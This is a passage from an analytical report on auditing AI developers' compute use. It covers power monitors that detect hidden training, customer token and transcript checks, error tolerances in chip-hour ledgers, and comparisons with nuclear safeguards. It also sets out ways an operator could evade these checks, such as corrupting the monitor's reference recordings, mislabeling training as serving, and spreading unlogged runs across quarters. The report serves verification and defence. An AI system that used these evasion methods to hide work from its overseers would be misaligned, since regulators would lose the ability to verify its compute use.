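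The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes within periods of serving. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, usually about three seconds after they began. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so those 47 are weaker evidence of how quickly the monitor responds.

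The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idle, and the alarm came during the idle time. It raised none during ordinary serving, but that part of the test lasted less than half an hour, so the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. If 10,000 idle chips each triggered one alarm every 8.35 hours, the checker would have about 1,200 alarms an hour to investigate, unless the system could combine them.

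The detector's results depend on its reference, the recordings used to train it on what is normal and to set its threshold. If the reference leaves out some declared work, the checker may find out quickly. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time.

If the operator trains a model while the checker is recording supposedly permitted work as a reference, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work, so the checker may not notice that the reference is corrupt. Honest mistakes can have the same effect. With one poorly matched set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms.

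The checker can test for this by running some known training. The poorly matched monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of it, so the test would have exposed the fault. But in another case, a corrupt monitor that missed a disguised run would have passed this test, because it flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training. The checker therefore has to test the monitor with training that closely resembles what a dishonest operator might hide, and control the chip while making the reference.

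The reference also needs to come from more than one recording session. One made from a few minutes of a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of serving on other days. A company that serves many models would need recordings of all of them, and Kimpson did not test how much work that would take.

The two studies leave different questions open.

| | Simulated site | Bench measurement |
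|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Computer-generated power readings | Current into one real H200 |
| Scale | A data centre with many chips | One chip and a small model |
| Readings per second | At least 2 | About 200,000 |
| What the detector looks for | A regular training rhythm | Anything unlike the declared work |
| Detection without concealment | At least 96% of training runs | At least 99.9% of training windows |
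| Main weakness | No check against a real site | Needs a complete and honest reference |

Neither study is a field trial, and the bench results can't confirm the simulation because much of the rhythm at a large site comes from chips stopping to exchange results, which a single chip doesn't do. On one A100, the cycle changed the board's power by only about 0.4 per cent. The simulation can't show whether Kimpson's detector would work with thousands of sensors, or with one sensor on a group of chips. Kimpson also didn't test the disguise that reduced detection most in earlier studies, or an operator who adjusted the disguise after studying the detector.

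### Finding out who asked for the text

For serving and reinforcement learning, evidence about the people involved may be more useful than evidence about the chips. If a developer claims that customers used 54 million chip-hours, the customers should have sent requests and received answers.

| Evidence | What it can help to show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Whether chips trained together and whether answers left the site | The purpose of the text |
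| Customers' token counts | Whether demand explains the serving hours | Free use, and changes in efficiency |
| Sampled transcripts | What the model had to do | Text that nobody kept |
| Trusted hardware reports | Which program or model ran | Who wanted the result |
| Staff interviews | Why the work took place | Work that staff don't know about or won't discuss |

Heavy traffic between many servers would suggest that chips labelled as serving were training a model. Traffic across the site's boundary helps the checker detect reinforcement learning, because answers to customers have to leave the data centre, while rollouts (the outputs a model generates during this training) can stay inside. Text takes up little bandwidth, so the checker would have to count requests and answers rather than measure total data.

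Token counts from customers are useful because the developer doesn't control them. Suppose the serving chips average 2 million tokens per chip-hour and the developer claims 54 million chip-hours of serving, which implies 108 trillion tokens. If 8.64 million of those hours were actually spent on training, customers would have received only 90.7 trillion tokens, and the checker could ask the developer about the missing 17.3 trillion.

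That comparison requires an accurate production rate. If the true average could be 20 per cent lower, producing the customers' tokens could have taken up to 56.7 million chip-hours, which would eliminate the discrepancy. The rate depends on the model, the length of the prompts and how many requests the chips handle at once, so the checker should compare each model separately and measure its rate under similar demand.

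Financial auditors often ask a company's customers to confirm what they owe, which can expose invented sales. A compute checker could similarly ask a developer's customers to confirm their token counts. If 16 per cent of serving hours belonged to invented entries, a random sample of 20 entries, weighted by chip-hours, would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The method would be less useful if every customer were real and the developer had added a few extra chip-hours to each entry. It also can't confirm the public's use of free accounts, which may not be billed.

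Transcripts show what the model did. Thousands of scored attempts at the same task would suggest reinforcement learning, although a customer testing a model might produce something similar. The checker can also run the prompt again to see whether the named model gives the same answer. A commenter under the forum post *A system overview for near-term low-trust AI compute* reports that DeepSeek V4's inference code is fully deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. If so, an exact comparison would be easier than for training. A match would confirm that the named model produced the logged text, but not that a customer had asked for it.

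Proof of which model version the chips ran could be particularly useful here. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such proof as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate rollouts normally receive new weights as the model learns. If a developer could prove that a group of chips ran the same released model all month, it would therefore be unlikely that they were producing rollouts for a model in training. They could still have been using a finished model to write training data for another one.

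Companies are beginning to develop standard formats for such proof. In August, OPAQUE (2026), which sells secure computing software, announced a standard called TRACE, with AMD and Intel among its partners. The company says that a TRACE record can use evidence from the hardware to prove what software ran and which rules applied. Even if it works as claimed, the record would cover only machines that produce one. Proof of what software ran also would not show whether it was serving customers or producing training data, because the same serving program can do both.

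Staff are more likely to know what a job was for. AI Futures Project suggests that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the government imposes harsh penalties. Dean and Larsen point out that a group of employees might hide work from the company's own leaders. As AI agents start more of the jobs, fewer people may also be able to say what a particular job was for, so interviewers would need to consult the log during interviews.

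### When nobody may keep the transcript

Dean and Larsen's log has no transcript where the developer has agreed not to keep a customer's prompts and the model's answers.

This could leave a large part of the serving total without transcripts, its most direct evidence. If such agreements covered two-fifths of the example's serving hours, 21.6 million chip-hours, the same number the flagship run used, would have no transcripts. A checker who sampled only the surviving transcripts would learn nothing about those hours and should report them separately.

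Without seeing any of the text, the checker could ask the customer to confirm that the account was real and that the number of tokens was about right. If the agreement allowed it, the developer could keep a fingerprint of each deleted transcript, and a customer with its own copy could confirm that the fingerprints matched. Trusted hardware could also classify the text during processing and keep only the result, but the checker would have to trust the classifier and could not correct its mistakes later.

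Even retained transcripts may be confidential, because a customer that lets the developer store its data has not necessarily agreed to let an auditor read it. The auditor might have to work on the developer's premises or use software that reports only suspicious cases. Either arrangement would make an independent review harder.

### The dispute over capabilities and safety

No sensor can distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because the chips do the same work whatever the researchers hope to achieve. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and more useful.

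Dean and Larsen would classify each project by its effects. Their capabilities category includes experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports this work. They think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't use compute outside the category to advance its capabilities significantly. The test is sensible, but auditors would need considerable expertise to apply it, and the company will usually know more than they do about a project's likely effects.

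AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from work that improves a company's models, partly because most research is probably a mixture of the two. It therefore wants companies to publish the code and results of the safety research that counts towards its proposed minimum. A company that used this compute to improve its models would have little reason to do so, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The auditor could then check whether the company had published the work without judging its purpose.

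The drawback is that researchers may learn most by studying a company's newest models, but the company won't want to publish the code behind them, so it might choose less relevant experiments. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of 5 per cent of compute, which is low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities. Companies could withhold some code, such as anything that revealed a model's design, and ask auditors to approve further redactions. If the arrangement worked, the minimum could rise to 25 per cent.

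Chip-hours would still need to be checked if research were published, because a company could publish a genuine safety experiment and overstate the compute it used. Published research can also speed up the whole industry, even if no single company gains an advantage. AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that using 25 per cent of compute for safety work would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 per cent directly for capabilities.

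It also regards a version without publication as a serious alternative. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using the results in its main models. The required minimum would change with that estimate. This version would protect more secrets, but it would require much of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute that companies use for R&D. Under such a cap, the auditor would not have to decide whether a project was safety or capabilities research, but would still have to check that the company had not logged R&D as serving. The cap would also limit safety research unless the rules exempted it, in which case the auditor would have to tell the two kinds of research apart.

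The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a narrower approach, which is to identify particular kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources into serving customers, developing applications or making further automation safer. Auditors would have fewer projects to classify, but they would need definitions precise enough to recognise the risky activities in a log.

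## How closely the totals must match

The totals in a ledger will never agree exactly, however carefully auditors define the categories. The checker therefore has to set a tolerance, the largest unexplained difference between the totals to accept without investigation. Whether a tolerance of 5 per cent is strict depends on how large a training run would fit inside it, so it is better to decide on the smallest run the check must catch and calculate the percentage from that.

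### Starting from the run

The developer in the quarterly ledger has 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP (9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations) per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If all of them trained models for 90 days at an MFU of 40 per cent, they would perform:

100,000 × (90 × 86,400) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A residual of 1 per cent leaves room for a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one of 6 per cent for about 1.8 × 10²⁵. To find the tolerance, the checker turns this around:

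**tolerance = FLOP of the run to exclude ÷ FLOP the whole fleet could perform**

To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the totals must match to within about 3.3 per cent. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 per cent is enough. The ledger's 7 per cent residual is small enough to rule out the larger run but too large to rule out the smaller one, even if every other entry is exactly right.

The result depends on the MFU of a run that the checker has never seen. At 60 per cent, the top of the usual range that Erben and colleagues give, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 4.7 million chip-hours instead of 7 million, and the tolerance would fall to 2.2 per cent. A cautious checker should therefore assume that an unlogged run had a high MFU.

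The table uses 40 per cent throughout and adds a fleet ten times as large.

| Run to exclude | FLOP | Tolerance, 100,000 chips | Tolerance, 1 million chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proposed international limit on training | 10²⁴ | 0.33% | 0.033% |
| DeepSeek-V3, official training | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| Fine-tuning threshold in California's SB 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9.8% | 0.98% |
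| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12% | 1.2% |
| Revoked US executive order | 10²⁶ | 33% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.5, low estimate | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 40% | 4.0% |

The first row comes from a ban that Scher and others proposed in 2025, which would also cover fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. The GPT-4.5 figure is converted from Epoch AI's low estimate of 86 million chip-hours. The high estimate, almost 400 million, is more than the smaller fleet could supply in a quarter.

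A tolerance of 3.3 per cent is not always enough to enforce the EU's threshold. The AI Act counts the cumulative compute behind a model, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If a developer logged 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model and left out another 10²⁴, the model's actual total would reach the threshold, but the missing compute would be only 0.33 per cent of what the smaller fleet could do. The checker would need to look most closely at models whose logged total is just below the threshold.

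Some rules set their limits in chips instead. According to ChinaTalk, the US export rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. At 40 per cent MFU, 760 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. They would make up less than 1 per cent of the fleet in the example, so a checker who accepts a 1 per cent mismatch could miss all of them.

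### Growing fleets and fixed thresholds

A million-chip fleet is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.19 million H100s, and ChinaTalk estimates that the rented clusters Chinese labs can use for frontier training amount to about 1.2 million.

In 90 days, a million H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the same MFU. A 1 per cent residual would be enough compute for a run nearly as large as Llama 3.1 405B's, and a 6 per cent residual would be enough for one of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the threshold in the revoked US order. To exclude a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the checker would need the totals to match within 0.33 per cent, while repairs alone took 2 per cent of capacity in the example's ledger.

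A run of a given size is harder to detect in a larger fleet because almost everything that might conceal it grows with the fleet. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours in either fleet, but the larger fleet has roughly ten times as many repairs, failed jobs and gaps in monitoring.

Better algorithms make a fixed threshold even harder to enforce. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that improved algorithms have the same effect as doubling a training budget every nine months. If that rate held for 18 months, a developer could use 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would previously have needed 10²⁵. Ruling out such a model would require lowering the tolerance from 3.3 to 0.8 per cent for the smaller fleet, and from 0.33 to 0.08 per cent for the larger one.

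This matters less if the rule targets whichever models are currently the most advanced. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the top 10 to 20 models, because tracking a particular level of ability becomes harder as algorithms improve. The threshold would rise over time, and if it rose as fast as the developer's fleet grew, the tolerance could stay at the same percentage. But a government that feared a specific ability, such as help with making weapons, could not raise its threshold just because companies had bought more chips.

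One remedy is to divide the million chips into ten groups of 100,000 and compare the logged and total compute of each group separately. An unlogged run of 10²⁵ FLOP inside one group would be 3.3 per cent of that group's capacity. This does not help if the run is spread evenly over all ten groups, since it would then be 0.33 per cent of each group's capacity.

### Training that fits under any tolerance

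Fine-tuning can be far too small to show up in the totals. To fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At an MFU of 40 per cent, this is about 295 chip-hours, or a day and a half on one eight-chip server. The ledger has a capacity of 216 million chip-hours, so the checker would have to match the totals to within about one part in 700,000.

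A developer could also learn something important about a new method from an experiment too small for any comparison of totals to reveal. When OpenAI developed GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A run of that size would take about 14,000 H100-hours, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the ledger's capacity.

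Even a tolerance of 0.1 per cent, which would be extremely ambitious, would allow a discrepancy of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in the smaller fleet, roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can now take millions of chip-hours, although *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes fine-tuning and similar enhancements as needing far less compute than pre-training. A checker might find a run of millions of chip-hours in the totals, but would have to examine individual jobs to enforce a ban on smaller work.

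### How errors combine

The residual is uncertain because the checker calculates it by subtracting several uncertain figures from another. The discussion so far has treated it as an exact number.

The checker has to convert the errors to the same unit before combining them. For example, if the ledger's figure of 99.36 million chip-hours for R&D is 7 per cent too high, the excess is about 6.5 million chip-hours, or 3 per cent of capacity.

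Suppose the checker is uncertain by 1 per cent of capacity about how many chip-hours were available, by 2 per cent about idle time and repairs, and by 3 per cent about the logged work. Each figure is a standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of an error. If the errors are random and independent, they will sometimes cancel out, and the checker can add them in quadrature, which means squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

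√(1² + 2² + 3²) = √14 ≈ 3.7 per cent

If they all push the residual in the same direction, they don't cancel at all:

1 + 2 + 3 = 6 per cent

For the example's fleet, these two results differ by about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice what DeepSeek used in V3's official training.

Errors can also be partly related. One faulty monitoring system might affect both the idle figures and the hours of logged jobs, for example. The general formula for the combined standard deviation, σ, is:

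σ² = Σσᵢ² + 2Σρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

The second sum includes each pair of errors once, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors in a pair, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. If every pair in the example has a correlation of 0.5, σ is exactly 5 per cent.

The checker should be slow to assume that errors are independent when the developer supplies the figures. A developer may choose how to estimate the hours lost to failed jobs, how to classify spares and which test to use for MFU. Each choice may be defensible, but if they all make the residual smaller, the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. This can happen without anyone lying, because staff who want the totals to match will probably stop looking for errors once they do.

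More measurements reduce random errors but not shared ones, such as the same calibration mistake in every sensor. If the power sensors on 100,000 chips each had an independent error of 5 per cent, the error in their average would be about 0.016 per cent.

How the errors combine affects where the checker should spend effort. When they add in quadrature, the largest error dominates, so halving the 3 per cent error in the example reduces the total from 3.7 to 2.7 per cent, while halving the 1 per cent error hardly changes it. When they add in full, removing a percentage point from any error lowers the total by one point.

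A reasonable approach is to treat the two types separately. Suppose the developer could have overstated its logged work by up to 3 per cent of capacity, while the 1 and 2 per cent errors are random. The random errors combine to 2.2 per cent, and multiplying by 1.64 gives a margin that they would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. The largest amount of unlogged work consistent with the ledger is then:

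7 + 3 + (1.64 × 2.2) ≈ 13.7 per cent of capacity

At an MFU of 40 per cent, that is about 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice what the residual alone suggested.

### False alarms and missed runs

An honest developer's residual will still vary from quarter to quarter. If the checker investigates every small increase, most investigations will find nothing, but if it investigates only very large increases, it will miss unlogged training runs.

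Suppose that honest quarters leave a residual around some known level, and that the measured figure varies around it with a standard deviation of σ in the familiar bell-shaped pattern. If the checker raises an alarm at 1.64σ above the usual level, an honest developer has a 5 per cent chance of triggering it. An unlogged run that uses a share *m* of capacity moves the whole pattern up by *m*, so the chance of an alarm becomes:

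**detection probability = Φ(m ÷ σ − 1.64)**

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, *m* has to be about 3.3 times σ.

To detect a run of 10²⁵ FLOP reliably in the smaller fleet, the checker therefore needs an error with a standard deviation of about 1 per cent of capacity. The run itself is only 3.3 per cent of capacity, so an error of that size is far too large.

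| Unlogged run (FLOP) | Share of capacity | Detected if σ = 1% | Detected if σ = 2% | Detected if σ = 3.7% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.6% | 49% | 20% | 11% |
| 10²⁵ | 3.3% | 95% | 49% | 22% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 6.5% | over 99.9% | 95% | 54% |
| 10²⁶ | 33% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A 5 per cent chance of a false alarm applies to every check, so the risk accumulates over repeated checks. With the fortnightly disclosures that Dean and Larsen suggest, an honest developer would have a 74 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year, if the errors in each period were independent. Reducing the chance to 1 per cent per check would lower that to 23 per cent, but the checker would then need an alarm level of 2.33σ, and a run would have to be about 4σ to have a 95 per cent chance of being detected.

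An alarm should therefore start an investigation that follows agreed steps, as Cankaya proposes for failed matches in re-execution. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the investigation must always end by attributing the anomaly to either technical error or malice. It warns against acting too soon, citing the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, when governments escalated on ambiguous technical evidence.

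The formula depends on an accurate figure for σ, which the checker has to get from tests. Some of the few measured results of this kind come from Kimpson's monitor of the current into a chip. It missed none of 188 hidden episodes, but if the episodes were independent, that is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The episodes also all involved one chip.

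An auditor could test a whole ledger in a similar way. With management's agreement, someone could remove a few real jobs from the reconciliation team's copy of the log without telling the team which ones. If 20 jobs were removed and the team found them all, its true detection rate for jobs of that size would probably be above 86 per cent.

### Small omissions over many periods

A developer can spread unlogged training over several quarters by resuming from a saved checkpoint each time. The smaller fleet could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ unlogged FLOP each quarter and stay within a 3 per cent tolerance, for a total of 3.7 × 10²⁵ in a year.

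The checker should also add up the residuals over time. If the developer leaves out the same amount every quarter, the missing total grows in proportion to the number of quarters, while the sum of independent random errors typically grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose σ is 2 per cent of a quarter's capacity and the developer leaves out 2 per cent each quarter. After nine quarters, the missing total is 18 per cent of a quarter's capacity, which is three times the 6 per cent standard deviation of the summed errors.

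| Quarters added together | Total left out, in quarters of capacity | Combined σ | Chance of detection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% | 26% |
| 4 | 8% | 4.0% | 64% |
| 8 | 16% | 5.7% | 88% |
| 12 | 24% | 6.9% | 97% |

A three-year wait for an answer is twice as long as Seferis and Fist expect a developer to spend on one model. In six quarters, using 2 per cent of its compute each quarter, the developer in the example could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the amount used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

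Adding up the quarters also does not remove a constant bias. If a bad formula makes the ledger overstate logged work by 2 per cent every quarter, the error accumulates as a series of omissions would. The checker has to find the cause, and cannot do so by collecting more of the same data.

Shorter periods are better for finding concentrated runs. If 20,000 chips performed 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks, they would use 3.3 per cent of the quarter's capacity but about a fifth of the fortnight's. A checker should test both fortnightly and cumulative totals, and count the false alarms from the two tests together.

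### How nuclear inspectors handle the same problem

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses, has worked with a balance of this type for decades. An operator measures the plutonium or uranium in a plant at the start and end of a period, and everything that enters or leaves in between. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

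**MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock**

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero at a nuclear plant that handles material as liquid or powder. Some of the material sticks to pipes, some goes into waste, and every measurement has an error. Inspectors therefore calculate the standard deviation of the MUF, σ_MUF, from the instruments' errors and the amounts measured, so they can judge whether the MUF is larger than measurement error would explain.

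The IAEA also uses a fixed threshold, the "significant quantity", which is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

At a large plant, a measurement uncertainty that is small as a percentage can still be too large in absolute terms. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel to separate the plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA's standard for expected measurement uncertainty at this type of plant is 1 per cent, which here is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. With the 5 per cent false-alarm rate used above, about 260 kilograms would have to go missing for an annual balance to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting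 the loss. Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms as reliably would require a σ_MUF of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent of the year's plutonium.

Similarly, the million-chip fleet's checker would need a standard deviation of about 0.1 per cent to detect a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter with the same reliability, which is a tenth of the standard for a reprocessing plant.

Small discrepancies have also accumulated in nuclear accounts. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that the smaller Tokai reprocessing plant had separated 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977, a shortfall of about 3 per cent. They later attributed most of it to plutonium in waste and to radioactive decay, but 59 kilograms, more than seven significant quantities, remained unexplained. The case shows that a militarily important amount of plutonium can go unexplained for many years in a plant under international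 inspection, although the shortfall was not evidence of diversion.

To supplement the annual balance, IAEA inspectors calculate balances more often, take their own samples, and use seals and cameras to follow material between measurements. They also look for undeclared activity elsewhere. A compute checker who cannot reduce σ to 0.1 per cent would likewise need network, power or on-site evidence that doesn't depend on the totals.

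### Where chip-hours differ from plutonium

Counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium in solution, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, like sealed fuel assemblies at a reactor. With good access, a checker could count the known chips with almost no error. Most of the uncertainty is about what the chips did.

That uncertainty is harder to resolve later for compute than for plutonium. Inspectors can return to a pipe, clean out the plutonium stuck in it and measure the amount. Once an hour of chip time has passed, they have nothing to measure unless someone kept records. A trained model is also easier to hide than plutonium, because a developer can copy its weights and move them without moving any chips.

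A ledger of chip-hours can balance perfectly even if its labels are false, whereas mislabeling plutonium doesn't change its physical properties. The same number of chip-hours, or the same amount of electricity, can also support very different amounts of computation, while a given mass of plutonium contains a definite number of atoms.

Nuclear inspectors also have a more stable target than compute checkers, who would have to halve their equivalent of the significant quantity every nine months as algorithms improved. Inspectors can estimate σ_MUF from decades of measurements, while compute checkers would have to start with assumptions and replace them as results came in.

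### Can auditing limit the error to 6 per cent?

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method of logging and auditing is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around the checks. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even when companies are under significant pressure to evade them.

The 6 per cent error rate is an estimate for a proposed VCAD audit system, not a measurement from one in use. Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

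The effect of a 6 per cent error also depends on what it is a percentage of. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping compute for capabilities at 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. If the error is 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent. If it is 6 per cent of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16 per cent. The first reading seems more natural for an audit of a company's whole compute, and it is safer for a regulator to assume.

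On that reading, the errors from all sources together have to fit within 6 per cent of capacity. Dean and Larsen mark seven types of attack on a diagram of their system, five between the chips and the database and two between the database and the published disclosure. The attacks include using external compute and misclassifying capabilities work. If all seven contributed equally and their errors added in full, the auditor would have to limit each error to less than 0.9 per cent of capacity. If the errors were random and independent, each could be as large as 2.3 per cent, but it would be unwise to rely on that figure when a developer may be trying to defeat the check.

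A single source of error could use up the allowance. If the R&D entries in the example's ledger were 15 per cent too high, the excess would be 6 per cent of capacity. Idle time takes 7 per cent of compute in Dean and Larsen's example, so idle hours without evidence could exceed the limit by themselves. Partner chips are a larger concern. Epoch AI estimates that they could change a developer's total by 10 to 25 per cent, although an auditor could remove much of that uncertainty by agreeing on the list of chips.

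An error of 6 per cent might be achievable with cloud records, reliable chip counters, re-execution and wide access to staff. But the evidence for the individual checks comes mostly from simulations, single chips and small clusters. It is not enough to establish the combined error at a large company trying to mislead its auditor.

Lifland wants the audit both to check the claimed allocation and to look for hidden uses, and the 6 per cent would also have to cover both parts. If the auditor were wrong about 4 per cent of the visible compute, for example, hidden uses could amount to no more than 2 per cent.

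An audit with a 6 per cent error could still be useful for Dean and Larsen's purpose. In their illustration, a company that slows down cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities from 66 per cent to 20. With an error of 6 percentage points, the true share might be 26 per cent, which would still be a very large reduction. But the auditor couldn't tell whether a company that reported 15 per cent was really at 20. Nor could the auditor rule out a particular run below 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a fleet of 100,000 H100s, or below 1.8 × 10²⁶ in a fleet of a million.

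A regulator could handle the error by deciding how much misuse to accept, as AI Futures Project does with its initial 5 per cent minimum for safety research. For a cap, the regulator would subtract the error from the limit. To be confident that no more than 15 per cent of compute went to capabilities, it would have to cap reported use at 9 per cent. An honest company would lose two-fifths of its permitted research compute, which would give it a good reason to help the auditor reduce the error.

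## What it takes to conclude that nothing else ran

A regulator who caps the share of compute spent on capabilities can allow for a few percentage points of error. A claim that a particular training run did not take place is harder to check, because the checker has to rule out a run that would not appear in the log.

To show that nothing else ran, the checker has to account for the chips an unlogged run would have needed. Re-executing logged jobs doesn't help rule out such a run, however many the checker tests. If verified work and idle time backed by evidence fill all but a small part of the available chip-hours, any unlogged run must fit within that remainder.

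*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to chips with security hardware. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which can read the data and instructions going in and out. The guarantee processor would sign a receipt for each piece of work, recording which data the chip processed and how many operations it performed. To prove it had trained no model above some FLOP limit, a developer would combine the receipts for everything its data centres ran. It would have to show that none of the work contributed to such a run, and that all the work together added up to the data centres' capacity. The guarantee processor would also confirm when a chip was idle or offline.

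In practice, the logged operations will not add up to the chips' total capacity, because even a busy chip runs well below its peak speed, and a count of operations can't show what the chip did with the rest of its time. The logs therefore have to account for all available chip-hours, and the operation counts help to check each job.

A sample can support the claim that nothing else ran if the checker draws it from the developer's total computing capacity instead of the log, as in Shavit's scheme. The checker picks chips and hours at random and asks what each chip was doing at that time.

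### Removing one premise at a time

The conclusion depends on six premises. The table shows what the checker can still claim if only one of them fails. It uses the quarterly ledger, with its 216 million chip-hours and 7 per cent residual, and its FLOP figures assume an MFU of 40 per cent.

| Premise | What the checker can claim without it |
|---|---|
| The chip list is complete | No large unlogged run took place on the listed chips |
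| The account covers the full period | No large unlogged run took place on the days covered; five missing days leave room for 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The logged quantities are right | The logged jobs took place, but their hours may include other work |
| The labels are right | Every job has an entry, but one of the entries may be the run in question |
| Idle time has evidence | The residual is 21 per cent of capacity, enough for 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
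| The residual is smaller than the run | No unlogged run was larger than the residual |

The checker can calculate how much missing days and unsupported claims of idle time weaken the conclusion that nothing else ran. An incomplete chip list weakens it more, because the checker doesn't know how many chips are missing. The guarantee processors would not remove this problem, since their receipts cover only the chips fitted with such a processor.

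False labels can invalidate the conclusion even when every chip-hour has an entry. The ledger lists 54 million chip-hours of customer service, enough for two and a half runs the size of the flagship. Petrie and colleagues accept that their hardware could not identify who benefits from a piece of work. It also could not easily detect a developer's plan to combine several separately trained networks into one larger system, because the networks would exchange almost no data during training.

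The logged quantities raise a similar difficulty, because a chip may receive data that took a lot of computation to produce elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem but think it is probably solvable.

### Showing that a chip was idle

Spares, repairs and ordinary idle time account for 14 per cent of the ledger, twice the residual, so the evidence for them matters a great deal.

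The simplest evidence is a rack meter reading that shows the machines were off, together with proof that nobody moved or rewired them. An inspector can get that proof by putting numbered seals on the rack doors and the power switch, photographing them and checking later that they are intact. United Nations advisers suggest meters that detect tampering and confirm remotely that their readings have no gaps. These meters can't show what a chip computed, but that doesn't matter if the chip had no power.

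Petrie and colleagues describe another possibility, in which a chip would need a time-limited digital licence to operate. An authority that issued no licence could offer this as proof that the chip had not run, though they note that proving nobody issued a licence is harder than proving somebody did.

Disconnecting the network links leaves the machines running but makes them much less useful for a large training run. An isolated server with eight H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP in six weeks, even at a model FLOP utilization of 60 per cent. A thousand such servers could perform a thousand times as much but could not easily train one model together. The checker would still have to prevent people from carrying trained weights out of the servers and combining them.

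#### Filling the memory

To prove that a chip is idle without switching it off, the research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* proposes filling the chip's memory so that it has no room for other work. In the simplest version, the checker sends enough random numbers to fill 99 per cent of the memory and asks for them back at the end of the period. The chip can't recreate random numbers it has lost, so a correct answer suggests that it stored them throughout.

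With the note's rounded figures for an H100, which give it 100 gigabytes of memory and a 0.1-gigabyte-per-second link to the checker, sending the numbers would take about 17 minutes per chip. A second version needs much less communication:

1. The checker sends a short random number, and the chip uses a slow calculation to expand it until it fills the memory.
2. The checker keeps sending new short numbers. For each one, the chip has to combine the new number with everything in its memory and return the result.
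3. The checker rejects any answer that is wrong or takes more than twice as long as an honest chip would need.

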